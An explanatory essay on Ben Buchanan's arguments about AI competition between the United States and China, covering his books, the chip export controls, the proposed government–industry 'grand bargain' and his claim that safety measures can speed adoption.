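# Ben Buchanan on US–China AI competition and democracy versus autocracy

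## What does Buchanan say AI will do for democracies and autocracies?

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) who worked in President Joe Biden's White House from 2021 to January 2025, finally as special adviser for AI. In his books, articles and government work, he has consistently argued that AI can strengthen either democracies or autocracies, that governments' choices will decide which, and that the United States should lead in the technology so that democracies have more say than autocracies in how it is used. By autocracies he mostly means China, which has large technology companies and a government that already uses AI to watch its population. He helped turn part of this argument into policy as one of a small group of officials who pushed for the US export controls of October 2022, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking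 equipment to China.

### From hacking to AI

Buchanan's early books were about hacking. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) is about how states come to fear one another's intrusions into their computer networks, and *The Hacker and the State* (2020) is about how governments use cyber attacks in everyday rivalry. He became interested in AI around 2014 or 2015, he told Jordan Schneider in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025. He had come to see hacking as cops and robbers on the internet, worth studying "as far as it goes", while AI raised questions about intelligence itself and seemed likely to affect much more of the world.

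He then directed the CyberAI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and left for the White House in 2021. By July 2022, according to Democracy Digest, he was an assistant director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. He later worked with the chief of staff's office on domestic AI policy. He estimates that the administration hired more than a thousand people across the agencies in 2023 and 2024 to give the government some competence in AI. He now works at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies.

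Buchanan has disclosed that he advises Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and other AI and cybersecurity companies. His tie to Anthropic is relevant to his argument because the company also holds that elected governments, not authoritarian ones, should be responsible for the rules of advanced AI, and because, as an American company, it stands to benefit from an American lead. But his views predate Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. He was telling Washington to concentrate on computing power in the summer of 2020.

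### Data, algorithms and compute

That advice came out of Buchanan's simple account of how modern AI works in a 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The triad consists of data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. To build a program that finds vehicles in drone footage, for example, engineers collect many thousands of images in which people have already marked the vehicles (the data). A learning procedure (the algorithm) has the program guess, compares each guess with the marks, and adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next guess is slightly better. Chips (the compute) do the arithmetic over and over until the guesses are good enough to use.

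Each input calls for different government policies. Data raises questions about who may collect and access it, how to protect privacy, and whether programs trained on it will treat people fairly. To get better algorithms, a state has to train or attract the researchers who write them, which makes immigration policy part of AI policy. Compute is the most physical input, so a government can count chips and stop shipments, which it cannot do with ideas. A small number of firms, nearly all in the United States or places friendly to it, make the most advanced chips and the machines that manufacture them.

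Which input matters most to AI has political consequences. In "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", a 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan argued that policymakers should stop fixating on data and focus on compute. A common view in Washington at the time was that data would decide the contest. On that view, China started ahead because it had 1.4 billion people and few legal limits on what the state could collect about them.

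Buchanan's evidence was the scaling laws. Early in 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as they used more compute to train it. The curve is a power law: if *C* is the compute and developers use it efficiently, the error is roughly proportional to *C* raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. This relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so anyone able to pay for more chips could predict roughly how much better the next model would be. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the scaling laws and GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, together gave him and others who would join the administration enough conviction to act.

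If Buchanan is right about compute, an autocracy's freedom to gather data matters less than it seems to, and control of the chip supply matters more. That supports his case that AI does not inherently favour autocrats, but only for the most capable models. Software that recognises faces or flags forbidden words needs far less compute than a leading language model, so a government short of the best chips can still run a great deal of it.

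### The New Fire

Buchanan built the triad of data, algorithms and computing power into a larger argument in *The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI* (2022), which he wrote with Andrew Imbrie, a former CSET fellow who had moved to the State Department. The title compares AI to fire because people can use either to build or to destroy. Ringquist (2024), who reviewed the book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, summarised its argument as a warning that the triad will serve disinformation, hacking and weaponry unless people control AI and deliberately develop it for better ends.

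Buchanan and Imbrie take seriously the view that autocrats stand to gain most from AI. The most obvious reason is that repression takes labour. The people who listen to calls, read the post and follow suspects have to be paid, and they sometimes refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic, in its own case for democratic leadership, says this dependence on human enforcers has historically limited how far authoritarian rule could reach. Software that matches faces across street cameras, or deletes a banned phrase as soon as someone posts it, weakens that limit. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made a related argument, that AI works better when data is held in one place, which The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI* cites as the case to answer. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information centrally but were bad at using it, and machine learning may help today's dictatorships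 use it well.

Abroad, autocrats' supposed advantage comes from what they are willing to do. They can spread machine-written falsehoods through another country's open press and social media while censoring their own. They may also build weapons that democracies would hesitate to build. Ringquist notes that Buchanan and Imbrie assume autocratic regimes will have fewer qualms about machines that kill without a human decision. That assumption is reasonable but could be wrong. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to distrust a weapon that acts without orders, and a democracy that is losing a war may quickly abandon its scruples.

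Under China's policy of civil-military fusion, the state compels civilian technology companies to serve its needs. Google, by contrast, was able to stop working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to sort through drone footage with machine learning. The company let the contract lapse after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018.

Buchanan and Imbrie call it too fatalistic to conclude that democracies will lose because they are democracies. In a summary of the book for *Fast Company*, which Democracy Digest reported in July 2022, they wrote that the outcome is "far from preordained". They argue that democracies can agree on norms for using AI at home and abroad that guard against bias and protect civil liberties. Democracies can also bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies in ways that uphold democratic values and put autocracies on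 the defensive. Above all, they have what Buchanan and Imbrie call an innovative ecosystem, the mix of companies, universities and money from which the next advances are likely to come.

The list rests on a general claim that technology "shapes and is shaped by human choices and society". If so, the outcome isn't fixed and democracies could come out ahead, but the claim doesn't show that they will. The best reason offered for thinking they will is the ecosystem, since it is a present advantage rather than a hope about conduct. But the ecosystem helps democracies invent AI, and doesn't protect people whose governments can buy or copy existing surveillance tools. Ringquist also remarks that many countries, free to learn from the American or the Chinese uses of AI, have not chosen the American model.

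The claim that people shape technology also explains how the authors treat other people's views of AI, which they sort into three camps. Evangelists see AI chiefly as a means to knowledge and human welfare and want to share it widely. Warriors see it as an instrument of national power and want their own side to have it first. Cassandras, named after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, warn that AI systems will fail dangerously and that tyrants will use them.

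Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras disagree about Project Maven's software. Evangelists see a program that finds trucks in aerial video as similar to one that finds tumours in scans, and they object that military contracts pull good researchers away from the medical work. Warriors point to analysts who have more footage than they could ever watch, and to a Chinese rival whose engineers have no right to refuse the work. Cassandras worry that the program will mistake a bus for a missile launcher when footage looks unlike the images it learned from, and that somebody will eventually connect it to a weapon. Each camp has a valid point, and Buchanan and Imbrie caution, as The American Mind puts it, against letting any one of them dominate the conversation.

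On chips, Buchanan himself has leaned towards the warriors. He told ChinaTalk that his view of the export controls "was always maximalist" and that, given another chance, he would have done more and sooner. But he thought it right that such a measure had to get through a long debate between government departments first, because it would cut off the most populous country in the world (as he described China) from an important technology. China's government has no comparable need to persuade anyone. Buchanan sees the delay as a drawback that a democracy should accept, within limits, and where those limits lie is a recurring question in his next book.

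### The Bitter Struggle

Buchanan and Tantum Collins, a former White House director for technology and national security, wrote *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World* (2026), which Penguin Random House listed for publication on 10 November 2026. In the same week, the political scientist Ian Bremmer interviewed Buchanan for GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026) about what winning that race would mean and how democracies can compete "without sacrificing their values".

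*The New Fire*, published in 2022, covered a range of AI tools for hacking, propaganda and war. The new book, according to its publisher's description, is about AI that can outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, which humanity "may soon create" and which would give its owner unprecedented power. This is close to what many researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term Buchanan uses but dislikes. Such AI would raise the stakes, because a country can tolerate being second in one of many tools, but if a single kind of system confers general power, which country builds it first could determine a great deal. Buchanan and Collins therefore ask democracies to achieve preeminence, a word Buchanan takes from John F. Kennedy.

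Preeminence in AI requires using it as well as inventing it, and according to the publisher, democracies are so far failing to put it to use. Buchanan had already explained this worry to ChinaTalk, where he divided the competition with China into contests to build the best models, to spread them through the world's markets, and to adopt them for national security. He gave the example of the tank, which the British and the French invented in the First World War but never quite worked out how to use. The Germans did, and used it to advance across Europe at the start of the Second. He fears that American companies will invent the most powerful AI but that another country's armed forces will be the first to understand it.

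Buchanan thinks the danger is greater because AI comes almost entirely from private companies, whereas the government paid for nuclear weapons and the space programme. The government therefore has to persuade firms it doesn't own and retrain agencies that believe they have been doing AI since the 1980s. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay that preceded the book, Buchanan and Collins (2025) proposed a formal exchange of help between the technology industry and the government.

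*The New Fire* presented democracy and autocracy as the main opponents. According to its publisher, *The Bitter Struggle* places the deepest challenge inside democracies, where AI will force a conflict between security and liberty, speed and caution, and power and principle. This shift is the newest part of the book. Military adoption of AI is one example of the conflict. Buchanan wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use each new model in their missions soon after its release, including on classified networks. He also told ChinaTalk that these agencies can reasonably move more slowly than a small start-up because lives depend on their work. He is surely right on both counts, but an official who has to set the date for switching on a system can't be both as fast and as careful as he wants.

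The description ends more confidently, with the claim that democracies have every advantage they need "except, perhaps, the conviction to act". This fits awkwardly with what comes before it. If speed and caution are both worth having, some of the hesitation in democracies is the ordinary result of weighing one against the other, and more conviction would mean giving caution less weight. Conviction would help with failures caused by neglect. Buchanan has complained, for example, that the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the export controls is underfunded. It is less clear that conviction would resolve disagreement about how much surveillance a free country should accept.

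### How firm is the line between the two kinds of state?

The division into democracies and autocracies is hardest to maintain when it comes to surveillance. In 2022 the International Forum for Democratic Studies, part of the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy, published a report on AI surveillance that Democracy Digest set beside Buchanan and Imbrie's argument. The report supports them in part, since it found the most dystopian uses in closed autocracies, above all China. But it also found risks in every type of regime, and companies based in democracies selling in the same global market as Chinese ones. It paid particular attention to "swing states", countries that mix democratic and autocratic habits, where new surveillance powers could lead to illiberal rule. These countries do not fit clearly into either category, although AI may make the most difference there.

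Ezra Klein, the *New York Times* columnist, raised concerns about AI surveillance by democratic governments when he interviewed Buchanan in March 2025. Democracies, too, have relied on the state lacking the labour to watch everyone. Their agencies hold or can buy enormous quantities of data about citizens, and the shortage of people to read it has protected privacy about as well as the law has. AI ends that shortage, so agencies could read much more of the data without any change in the law.

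Judging by his policy work, Buchanan's reply is that democracies can write rules for themselves. He helped write the National Security Memorandum of October 2024, President Biden's directive on the use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies. The framework issued with it barred those agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech. Chinese citizens have no comparable promise that a court might enforce. However, the US rule was an executive one, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

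It also leaves out most of the world. Irion discussed this gap in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, after the US Department of Defense dropped Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over who decides how the military uses AI, and made a deal with OpenAI instead. The public argument was about surveillance inside the United States. Irion argued that where constitutional protection covers only domestic surveillance, everyone else becomes a legitimate target. The difference between American and Chinese AI is therefore smaller for a person in Nairobi or Jakarta than for a person in Ohio. There is still a difference, because American courts, newspapers and elections can expose and punish abuses, sometimes including abuses abroad. But Buchanan's case for democratic leadership concerns the whole world, and the safeguards he can point to are mostly national.

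A defender of the distinction between democracies and autocracies could answer that it describes restraints on governments, not their virtue. On this reading, a democracy is a state in which somebody outside the government can find out what it is doing with AI and make it stop. Buchanan and Imbrie's insistence on norms "at home and abroad" suggests that they never thought democracies were safe by nature. This version of the distinction is better, but it makes democracy a matter of degree, and a country can become less democratic while it is winning the AI race.

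American partnerships in the Gulf are harder to fit into even the improved version of the argument. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and the Biden administration, in which Buchanan was then serving, favoured the arrangement for that reason. The deal makes sense as a move against China, but it also gave advanced American technology to an autocracy.

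Buchanan's account of the competition implies that such deals will probably recur. One of his three contests is for the global market and the loyalty of developing nations, and many of the governments in that market are not democratic. If American firms refuse to sell to them, Chinese firms will gain customers. If American firms do sell, some buyers will use AI for the purposes that *The New Fire* warned about. Keeping America ahead of China and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies require the same policy on chips for Beijing, but different policies on a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

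## Why does he want the United States to lead, and how?

Buchanan argues that the United States should lead because whether technology does good or harm depends on how people decide to use it, and the country furthest ahead has the most say in those decisions. In his March 2025 interview with Klein, he took this argument from President John F. Kennedy's September 1962 speech at Rice University on why Americans should go to the moon. Kennedy said that space science "has no conscience of its own" and that the United States could help decide between peace and war in space only from "a position of pre-eminence".

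Kennedy claimed that a country needs preeminence to have influence, not that the influence would turn out well. The history of space supports even that claim only loosely. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man in orbit before he spoke, and the two rivals agreed to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, when the race to the moon was undecided and neither was safely ahead. So the claim that leading in a technology lets a country shape its use needs evidence.

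In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins argue that people everywhere benefit from rules the United States writes with other democracies, and that if China led in AI, its security agencies might bend global technical standards towards Chinese censorship.

He gave Klein a more pointed example, in which China had AI that could carry out cyber operations and analyse intelligence, and the United States had nothing comparable. He told ChinaTalk that hacking depends on a small number of very skilled people, who find few software flaws in a year. A system that found flaws quickly would let China enter American networks while it repaired its own. Intelligence agencies are also short of analysts. Buchanan thinks defenders could eventually gain more than attackers, because programmers could run the same flaw-finding tools before releasing their code, but he expects a difficult transition first.

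The example is persuasive about the danger of falling behind, but it is a weaker argument for a large lead, because the United States would also avoid that danger if it were level with China. Buchanan would presumably answer that nobody can aim for a tie in a technology that changes this fast, and that a country with a large lead can make some mistakes without falling behind.

### Why chips come first

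Buchanan thinks the United States can best hold such a margin in compute. In his 2020 article "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", he called it "a powerful point of leverage between nations". OpenAI estimated that the compute used for training in leading AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, equivalent to 3,640 quadrillion per second for a day. The scaling laws gave him reason to expect that even more compute would keep producing better models.

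At the time, companies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the chips produced there. Its planners had first tried to build a competitive industry in 1977 and started again in 2014 with a large national fund.

Buchanan conceded in the same article that controls on chips might have diminishing returns. By keeping Western competitors out, they "could simply help China build its industry in the long run". He thought limits on chipmaking equipment were more promising, because China would find the machines harder to make. Yet equipment is the part of the eventual controls that he most clearly wishes had been stricter.

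### What the October 2022 controls did

Earlier US rules had barred chip sales to military users in China but allowed sales to civilian customers. Resellers in China reliably got the chips to the armed forces anyway, according to *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre. In October 2022 the Commerce Department therefore restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to all of China. The restriction covered chips that exceeded both a threshold for how fast they calculate and a threshold for how fast they exchange data with other chips. Weaker chips stayed legal so that Chinese designers would not have the market to themselves. The department also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.

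Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, soon got around the rules by slowing the connection between chips while largely keeping their calculating speed. It sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's calculating power divided by its area. The new measure also covers small but powerful chips that a buyer could combine. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used it from the start.

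He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner than the government did, in December 2024. This memory is stacked beside a processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. He described a more aggressive option for chipmaking equipment, which was to apply the foreign direct product rule, as the government had done for chips. The rule extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The government instead negotiated equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Schneider told him that one Chinese factory could be on the US blacklist while another across the street was not, and that equipment exports had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan still wants tighter equipment rules.

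He maintains that the controls were sensible whether or not anyone believed in AGI. Officials justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and he says that justification was entirely true. But Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts that Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, identified "the real cause" as the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The two explanations are compatible, since chips can improve AI without producing AGI, but they imply different estimates of how much the policy is worth. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than an AI industry, and a determined government can probably get a few thousand despite the rules. Restricting sales to an entire country makes most sense if very large quantities matter, and AI is the main reason to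 think they do.

That leaves the controls open to the objection in the title of the Brookings article. If superintelligence is within reach, a rival will struggle to imitate it quickly, and Washington should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. If progress levels off, China will have time to catch up, and the lost sales and the push towards Chinese self-sufficiency may outweigh the benefit of the delay. Buchanan's reply rests partly on a forecast. He told ChinaTalk that he saw no sign of progress slowing, and cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had improved a matrix multiplication used to train AI by 23 per cent. He can also say that AI well short of superintelligence already helps hackers and intelligence analysts. Both replies are reasonable, but the first gives stronger support to a policy with such serious drawbacks, so the case for the controls depends on his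 expectations about AI more than he acknowledges.

### What the lead is for

In the same interview, Buchanan said that even the best defence of the policy is that a lead in compute "buys us time", and that a country that wastes that time gets "zero points".

A rough calculation suggests how much time the US lead in computing power provides. US firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. If the compute behind the best models grows by a factor *g* each year, a country with *k* times less reaches the leader's present level after log *k* / log *g* years. Compute grew about eightfold a year over the period Buchanan described in 2020. At that pace, a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute is about eleven months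 behind. If compute only doubled each year, it would be nearly three years behind. A huge lead in hardware can therefore amount to a fairly short lead in time, although the calculation ignores better algorithms, and a country's total compute is not the same as the compute behind any one model.

Buchanan wants to use the time mainly to get AI into the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Where he talks about gaining time, he does not propose using it to slow development. Of his three contests (building the best models, spreading them through the world and adopting them for national security), compute helps most with the first, but he fears the United States will lose the third. He wants agencies to redesign their work around AI, much as factory owners once had to rearrange their plants around engines and electricity. He has asked who will be AI's Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built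 the US Navy's nuclear fleet. He said that for basically his whole time in the White House he could not use the new models on government computers, even unclassified ones. He also wants more electricity for data centres and more people to enforce the export controls.

His comparison with the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany used better, supports the point about adoption. In May 1940 the French and British had more tanks than the Germans, who won by concentrating theirs and coordinating them by radio. But Germany's enemies later learned its methods, built far more tanks and won the war. Greater capacity can therefore make up for slow adoption if a country survives the opening campaign, which France did not.

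Kahl doubts that there is a single AI race to win. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, count at least five: innovation, adoption by national security agencies, adoption across the economy, influence over the world's AI ecosystem and a race to the bottom. This is a good criticism of politicians who imagine a sprint to AGI. It applies less obviously to Buchanan, since he identifies three of the five contests himself and told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on superintelligence.

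The criticism applies more strongly to the word "preeminence", because a country can be ahead in one contest and behind in another, and a measure that helps in the first may hurt in the second. Export controls, for example, protect the American lead in AI models, but every licence that Washington requires from a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil makes American technology a little harder to choose. Buchanan has not explained how he would trade off one contest against another.

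### The grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins wrote *The AI Grand Bargain* for the November/December 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs* because they thought private companies could not keep the lead by themselves. Under their plan, the government would first make it quicker to build power stations and connect data centres to the grid. Anthropic had estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

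The government would also admit more foreign scientists. A Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The government would also help companies keep out spies by sharing intelligence about hacking attempts, helping to vet foreign recruits and advising on security. Buchanan and Collins worry particularly about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them gets the result of the training without needing the chips, so one theft could undo much of what the export controls achieve.

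In return, companies would pay for the new power supply themselves, explain their technology to officials, and cooperate more closely with the government on safety testing. They would also help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy and use frontier models, with company engineers giving hands-on guidance. Companies that took national security work would meet security standards like those for other defence contractors. The model is nineteenth-century American railways, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government arranged the permits and set safety rules.

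Each side would get something it needs, but the companies' part of the bargain is easier to promise than to specify. Buchanan and Collins say that developers will trust the government only if there are strict limits on surveillance and other abuses, like the limits in the National Security Memorandum. But the bargain also needs a way to settle disputes like the later one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the essay offers little beyond "constant renegotiation and rebalancing". The government's part would also save money and trouble for the AI companies, including Anthropic, which Buchanan advises.

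### Should America sell China the chips?

Buchanan's other writing of 2025 opposed the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April, then reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). The idea is that developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, which deprives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of the customers and income they need to improve.

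Buchanan (2025) called the reversal "a profound mistake" in his *New York Times* essay that month, *America Will Come to Regret Selling A.I. Chips to China*. The H20 had a mediocre processor but a lot of high-bandwidth memory, so it beat the restricted H100 at running AI models, though not at training them, and running models was becoming the larger part of demand. He did not think Huawei was about to take the market, because by the administration's own figures China could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while American companies sold more than 10 million. Nvidia could also have put the H20's memory into better chips for American customers.

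In December President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25 per cent fee. Buchanan replied in the same newspaper with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Buchanan and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*, answered the argument about addiction by saying that China imports foreign technology until its own production catches up and then drops the foreign supplier, as it did with solar panels and electric vehicles. Within days of Trump's announcement, reports appeared that China would put another $70 billion into domestic chips.

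They have been right about that so far. After the July decision, Beijing told its regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in Nvidia's chips (Miller, *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*). By August 2026 China was admitting H200s only case by case while domestic chips took over the market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Some 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

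The harm that Buchanan and Pottinger predicted has been smaller than they feared, mostly because China has let in few of the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that millions of H200s could upend the competition, while a slow flow would do much less. According to House records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Washington approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". If Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong, China will gain three times as many as the administration thought China could make in a year, and Buchanan's warning will look much more accurate.

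### DeepSeek

The most public embarrassment for the export controls came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips, far fewer than American companies were thought to need. If clever engineering could replace hardware, restricting hardware looked futile, or even counterproductive, since scarcity had given DeepSeek a reason to find more efficient methods.

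Buchanan replies that DeepSeek itself complains of a shortage of chips. Its chief executive said in 2024 that access to them was the company's biggest impediment. Buchanan and Pottinger report that in 2025 the company tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips, and that when it released a model late that year, it acknowledged that the model still trailed American ones and blamed limited compute. The 2024 remark predates R1, so it cannot settle what R1 showed, but the later admission is good evidence that a lack of chips still holds DeepSeek back. More chips should also remain an advantage as methods become more efficient, because anyone who learns an efficient method can use it, and a company with ten times the chips can use it at ten times the scale.

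DeepSeek is also an imperfect test of the controls, because it used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 thresholds. Its success therefore supports Buchanan's better threshold as much as it counts against controls in general.

### Smuggling and the gap in late 2026

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls was that the US government could not enforce them. He rejected that argument, but events in 2026 have strengthened it somewhat. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he said his company had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate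 testimony* (2026).

Chinese companies can also rent the chips without importing them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. The rule closes a gap that the original controls left open for four years. It also gives the Commerce Department more enforcement work, and Buchanan wishes he had built up the department's capacity to do it.

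American models are ahead, but how far ahead depends heavily on the test. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Later that month Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, revised its index to include more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Kimi ranks twelfth in the world, down from fourth on the old version. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), who gives these figures in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), thinks the new test is fairer because models now have to carry out long and difficult work as well as answer questions.

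Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind American ones, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. That gap would fit Buchanan's account of compute, but Ahmed attributes it to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Distillation had let Chinese companies learn from American models without matching the compute behind them. Some of the American lead may therefore come from companies guarding their models' answers, which they could do even without export controls on chips.

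## How does he reconcile safety with competition?

Buchanan holds that a government can make AI safer without falling behind, and that well-chosen safety measures can put it further ahead. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". A few weeks later Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, played Buchanan a clip in which Vance called the usual response to new technology "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". Buchanan agreed with much of the speech, including its emphasis on workers and on American preeminence, but disagreed that safety and opportunity are fundamentally in tension. He said history suggests that "the right amount of safety action unleashes opportunity and in fact unleashes speed".

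Buchanan added that some rules overreach and stifle a technology. That makes his claim hard to test, because if a rule slows an industry, he can say it was the wrong amount of regulation. To be useful, the claim needs a way to tell in advance which measures will help, and his main example provides part of one.

### Brakes, signals and gauges

Buchanan's example is the American railways, which he says his colleagues studied a lot and discussed with President Biden. Early trains crashed often, and people were reluctant to ride them. Then the railways adopted block signalling, air brakes and a standard track width. Block signalling divides a line into sections and admits one train at a time to each, which prevents trains from running into the back of one another. Air brakes replaced brakes set by men who ran along the roofs of the cars turning handwheels. In George Westinghouse's 1872 design,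 a drop in air pressure applies the brakes, so a train that breaks in two stops automatically. In Buchanan's account, such standards made the railway system of the late 1800s possible, because people use a technology once they trust it.

Passengers' trust was only part of the benefit. Better brakes also let trains run faster, and good signals let more trains share a line. The standard gauge mainly saved companies from unloading freight wherever two widths of track met, so it is better evidence for common standards than for safety.

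The history also fits Buchanan's story about reluctant passengers less well than he suggests. Americans built and rode railways widely while they were still dangerous. The network grew from about 30,000 miles in 1860 to more than 160,000 in 1890, and Congress did not require air brakes until 1893. Americans have taken up chatbots in a similar way. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, when the United States had no federal law on the safety of such systems.

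Trust probably matters more to buyers who have to answer for mistakes, such as hospitals, banks and armed forces. A general who cannot tell when a program will fail has good reason not to use it. Buchanan's argument is therefore strongest for the armed forces, where he most needs it to hold because he fears that America's military will adopt AI too slowly.

### The executive order and the memorandum

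The whole administration produced Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 300 times the compute behind GPT-3. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to describe how they protected their model weights and share the results of safety tests in which people try to make a model do harm. No publicly known model had reached the main threshold when Biden signed the order.

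The reporting rules set no standard for models to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release. Buchanan says the leading companies had not known the rules were coming and were not all thrilled by them, which he offers as evidence that the companies had not asked for them. He told ChinaTalk that one chief executive estimated compliance took about one employee-day a year. Rules this light can hardly have slowed anyone down, but for the same reason they are not evidence that safety brings speed.

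The administration held off on restricting models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can build on such a model, but they can also fairly easily remove its safeguards, including a refusal to help make a biological weapon. The order called for a study, and the resulting July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Buchanan agreed with that conclusion and supported continuing to monitor the models as they improved.

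The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 is closer to the railway argument, because it paired faster adoption with limits on use. Buchanan's example of adoption is software that picks out the most important satellite images for a human analyst. The accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over the president's decisions on nuclear weapons or to track people for exercising their constitutional rights. It also required agencies to assess the risks before using AI for other purposes with serious consequences.

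Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the administration's version of Buchanan's argument in a speech on the day the White House published the memorandum. He argued that uncertainty makes officials cautious, so confidence that a system is safe and reliable would help them move faster. This is a plausible account of how bureaucracies behave, because an official who knows exactly what the rules forbid can approve everything else with less fear of a scandal. Buchanan described the memorandum more defensively to Klein, as part of an effort to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. He denied that the administration had tried to race ahead in military and intelligence uses. By late 2025, after leaving office, he was calling for much more speed in those same uses.

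President Trump rescinded the executive order as one of his first acts in office, and a few days later he told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Trump had not repealed the memorandum when Buchanan spoke to Klein in March 2025. His administration also kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up in the Commerce Department to test models with the companies' consent, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

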